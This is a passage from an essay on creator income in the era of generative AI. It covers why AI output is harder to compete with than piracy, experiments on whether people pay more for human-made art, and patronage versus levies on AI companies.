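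Direct payment is hardest for newcomers, who have no followers to convert into paying supporters. The small commissions that once paid them to practise are also the ones clients can most easily give to software. Kelsey and Schneier advise giving away the first books, but this works only for authors who can afford to write several before anyone pays. Established creators can fall back on patronage much more easily, so a shift from commissions to patronage would probably favour people who were famous before image generators arrived.

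### Why AI is harder to beat than piracy

A pirated copy of a novel competes with sales of that novel but not with sales of its sequel. It may even help sell the sequel, because someone who reads the first book for free may pay to see what happens next. A system in which fans pay for the next work depends on the author being the only person who can supply it.

AI output can compete with an author's next work. A reader who finishes chapter 11 can ask a chatbot for chapter 12 and have it in a minute, before the author has collected any pledges. Kelsey and Schneier's hash proves that the publisher released the promised text, but it can't prove that a person wrote it or stop someone else from writing a different chapter 12.

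Pirates could not copy a work that didn't exist yet, but now what nobody can copy is mostly the fact that a particular person made the work. That is probably enough to keep readers paying for a long story with characters they love, since they want to know what the author decided. It matters much less to a patron who pays $5 a month for a new fantasy landscape to use as a desktop background. If a quarter of the illustrator's 400 patrons are like that and leave, her income falls by $500 a month before fees, even if nobody copies any of her pictures.

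Commissions also lose some of their protection. Pirates couldn't copy a portrait of a customer's dog before someone had painted it, but an image generator can make one from a photograph. A human painter can still offer conversation, judgment and the pleasure of owning something she made.

### Do people pay more for human-made work?

Patronage can survive this competition if enough people care who made the work. Experiments suggest that people care when asked, but it is less clear that they pay for it.

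In experiments published in 2023, C. Blaine Horton and colleagues at Columbia University found that people valued art less when they were told that AI had made it, even when they said they couldn't tell it from human work. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that readers couldn't reliably tell AI poems from poems by famous writers. The readers rated the AI poems higher on average, but rated them lower when told that AI had written them.

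In 2025, Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College tested whether readers would give up more to finish a story they believed a person had written. They had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the writer Jason Brown, then told some readers the truth and others that Brown had written it. Everyone read part of the story and then had to give up some of their pay or time to see the ending. Readers who thought AI had written it judged it less authentic and more predictable, but they gave up as much to finish it as the others. Many said afterwards that they would have paid less if they had known AI wrote it.

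That result suggests that a "human-made" label won't sell stories by itself. But the readers were strangers offered one story, while patrons choose someone whose work they have followed, often for years. A better test would track a creator's patrons before and after a good AI clone of her appeared. Patreon's growth shows that fans are still willing to pay after the first years of generative AI, but not how much of that willingness depends on human authorship. Human authorship evidently didn't matter much to the stock-picture buyers in Goldberg and Lam's study.

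Fans who care who made a work need a way to find out. In January 2026 Bandcamp banned music made wholly or mostly by AI, which gives its customers some assurance, although someone still has to catch violations. Individual creators can show their sketches or film themselves at work, as Revoy does in sped-up videos of his painting. Paying members who watch a picture develop over several weeks have better evidence than a label on the finished work would give them. A dishonest creator could still use AI in private and lie to patrons about it.

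### Patronage or payment for training?

Conte thinks creators need both patronage from fans and payment from AI companies for training on their work. His company, Patreon, earns its money from patronage, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he expects people to keep enjoying human work long into the future. He also argues that "when we plan for humanity's future, we should plan for society's artists, too". According to Net Influencer, he is asking regulators to set standards, and Patreon promises not to train generative AI on its creators' work.

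Others regard chasing the AI companies as wasted effort. The painter Gwenn Seemel found her pictures in collections used to train AI and decided not to opt out. In *Why Human Art Will Always Be More Interesting to Us*, Seemel (2023) argues that artists were rarely paid before AI either, and she blames "our fellow human beings" rather than AI. She treats each advance in AI as a reminder to ask her audience for support, and pays for her videos partly with small donations. When she wrote the piece, she had been a full-time artist for twenty years and didn't know whether she could remain one.

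Seemel is right that opting out does nothing about the copies companies already have. She is also right that an afternoon spent asking readers for support will usually earn more than one spent hunting for clones. Five new patrons at $5 a month bring in about $240 a year after fees, whereas most takedown notices bring in nothing. But her argument is about how one artist should spend her time, and it doesn't count against a levy or a collective licence, which would take little effort from each creator once a society or union had done the lobbying.

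The strongest reason for wanting both patronage and a levy is that they reach different people. Patreon pays out about four times the $500 million a year that a 1% levy on OpenAI would raise, but only to people with fans. A levy could also reach session guitarists and textbook illustrators whom no patron has heard of, though $50 a year wouldn't help them much. Patronage is meant to fund work that fans want to see continue, not to compensate creators for what they have already contributed to a model, so a creator with 1,000 patrons has as good a claim to that compensation as one with none.

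Creators who give up on chasing clones should still pursue impersonators. An anonymous model that imitates Revoy's style may cost him little, but a fake membership page in his name would take money that readers meant for him and make them warier of paying anyone. Fake membership pages, like fake songs on a band's own Spotify page, are also easier to stop than imitations of a style.
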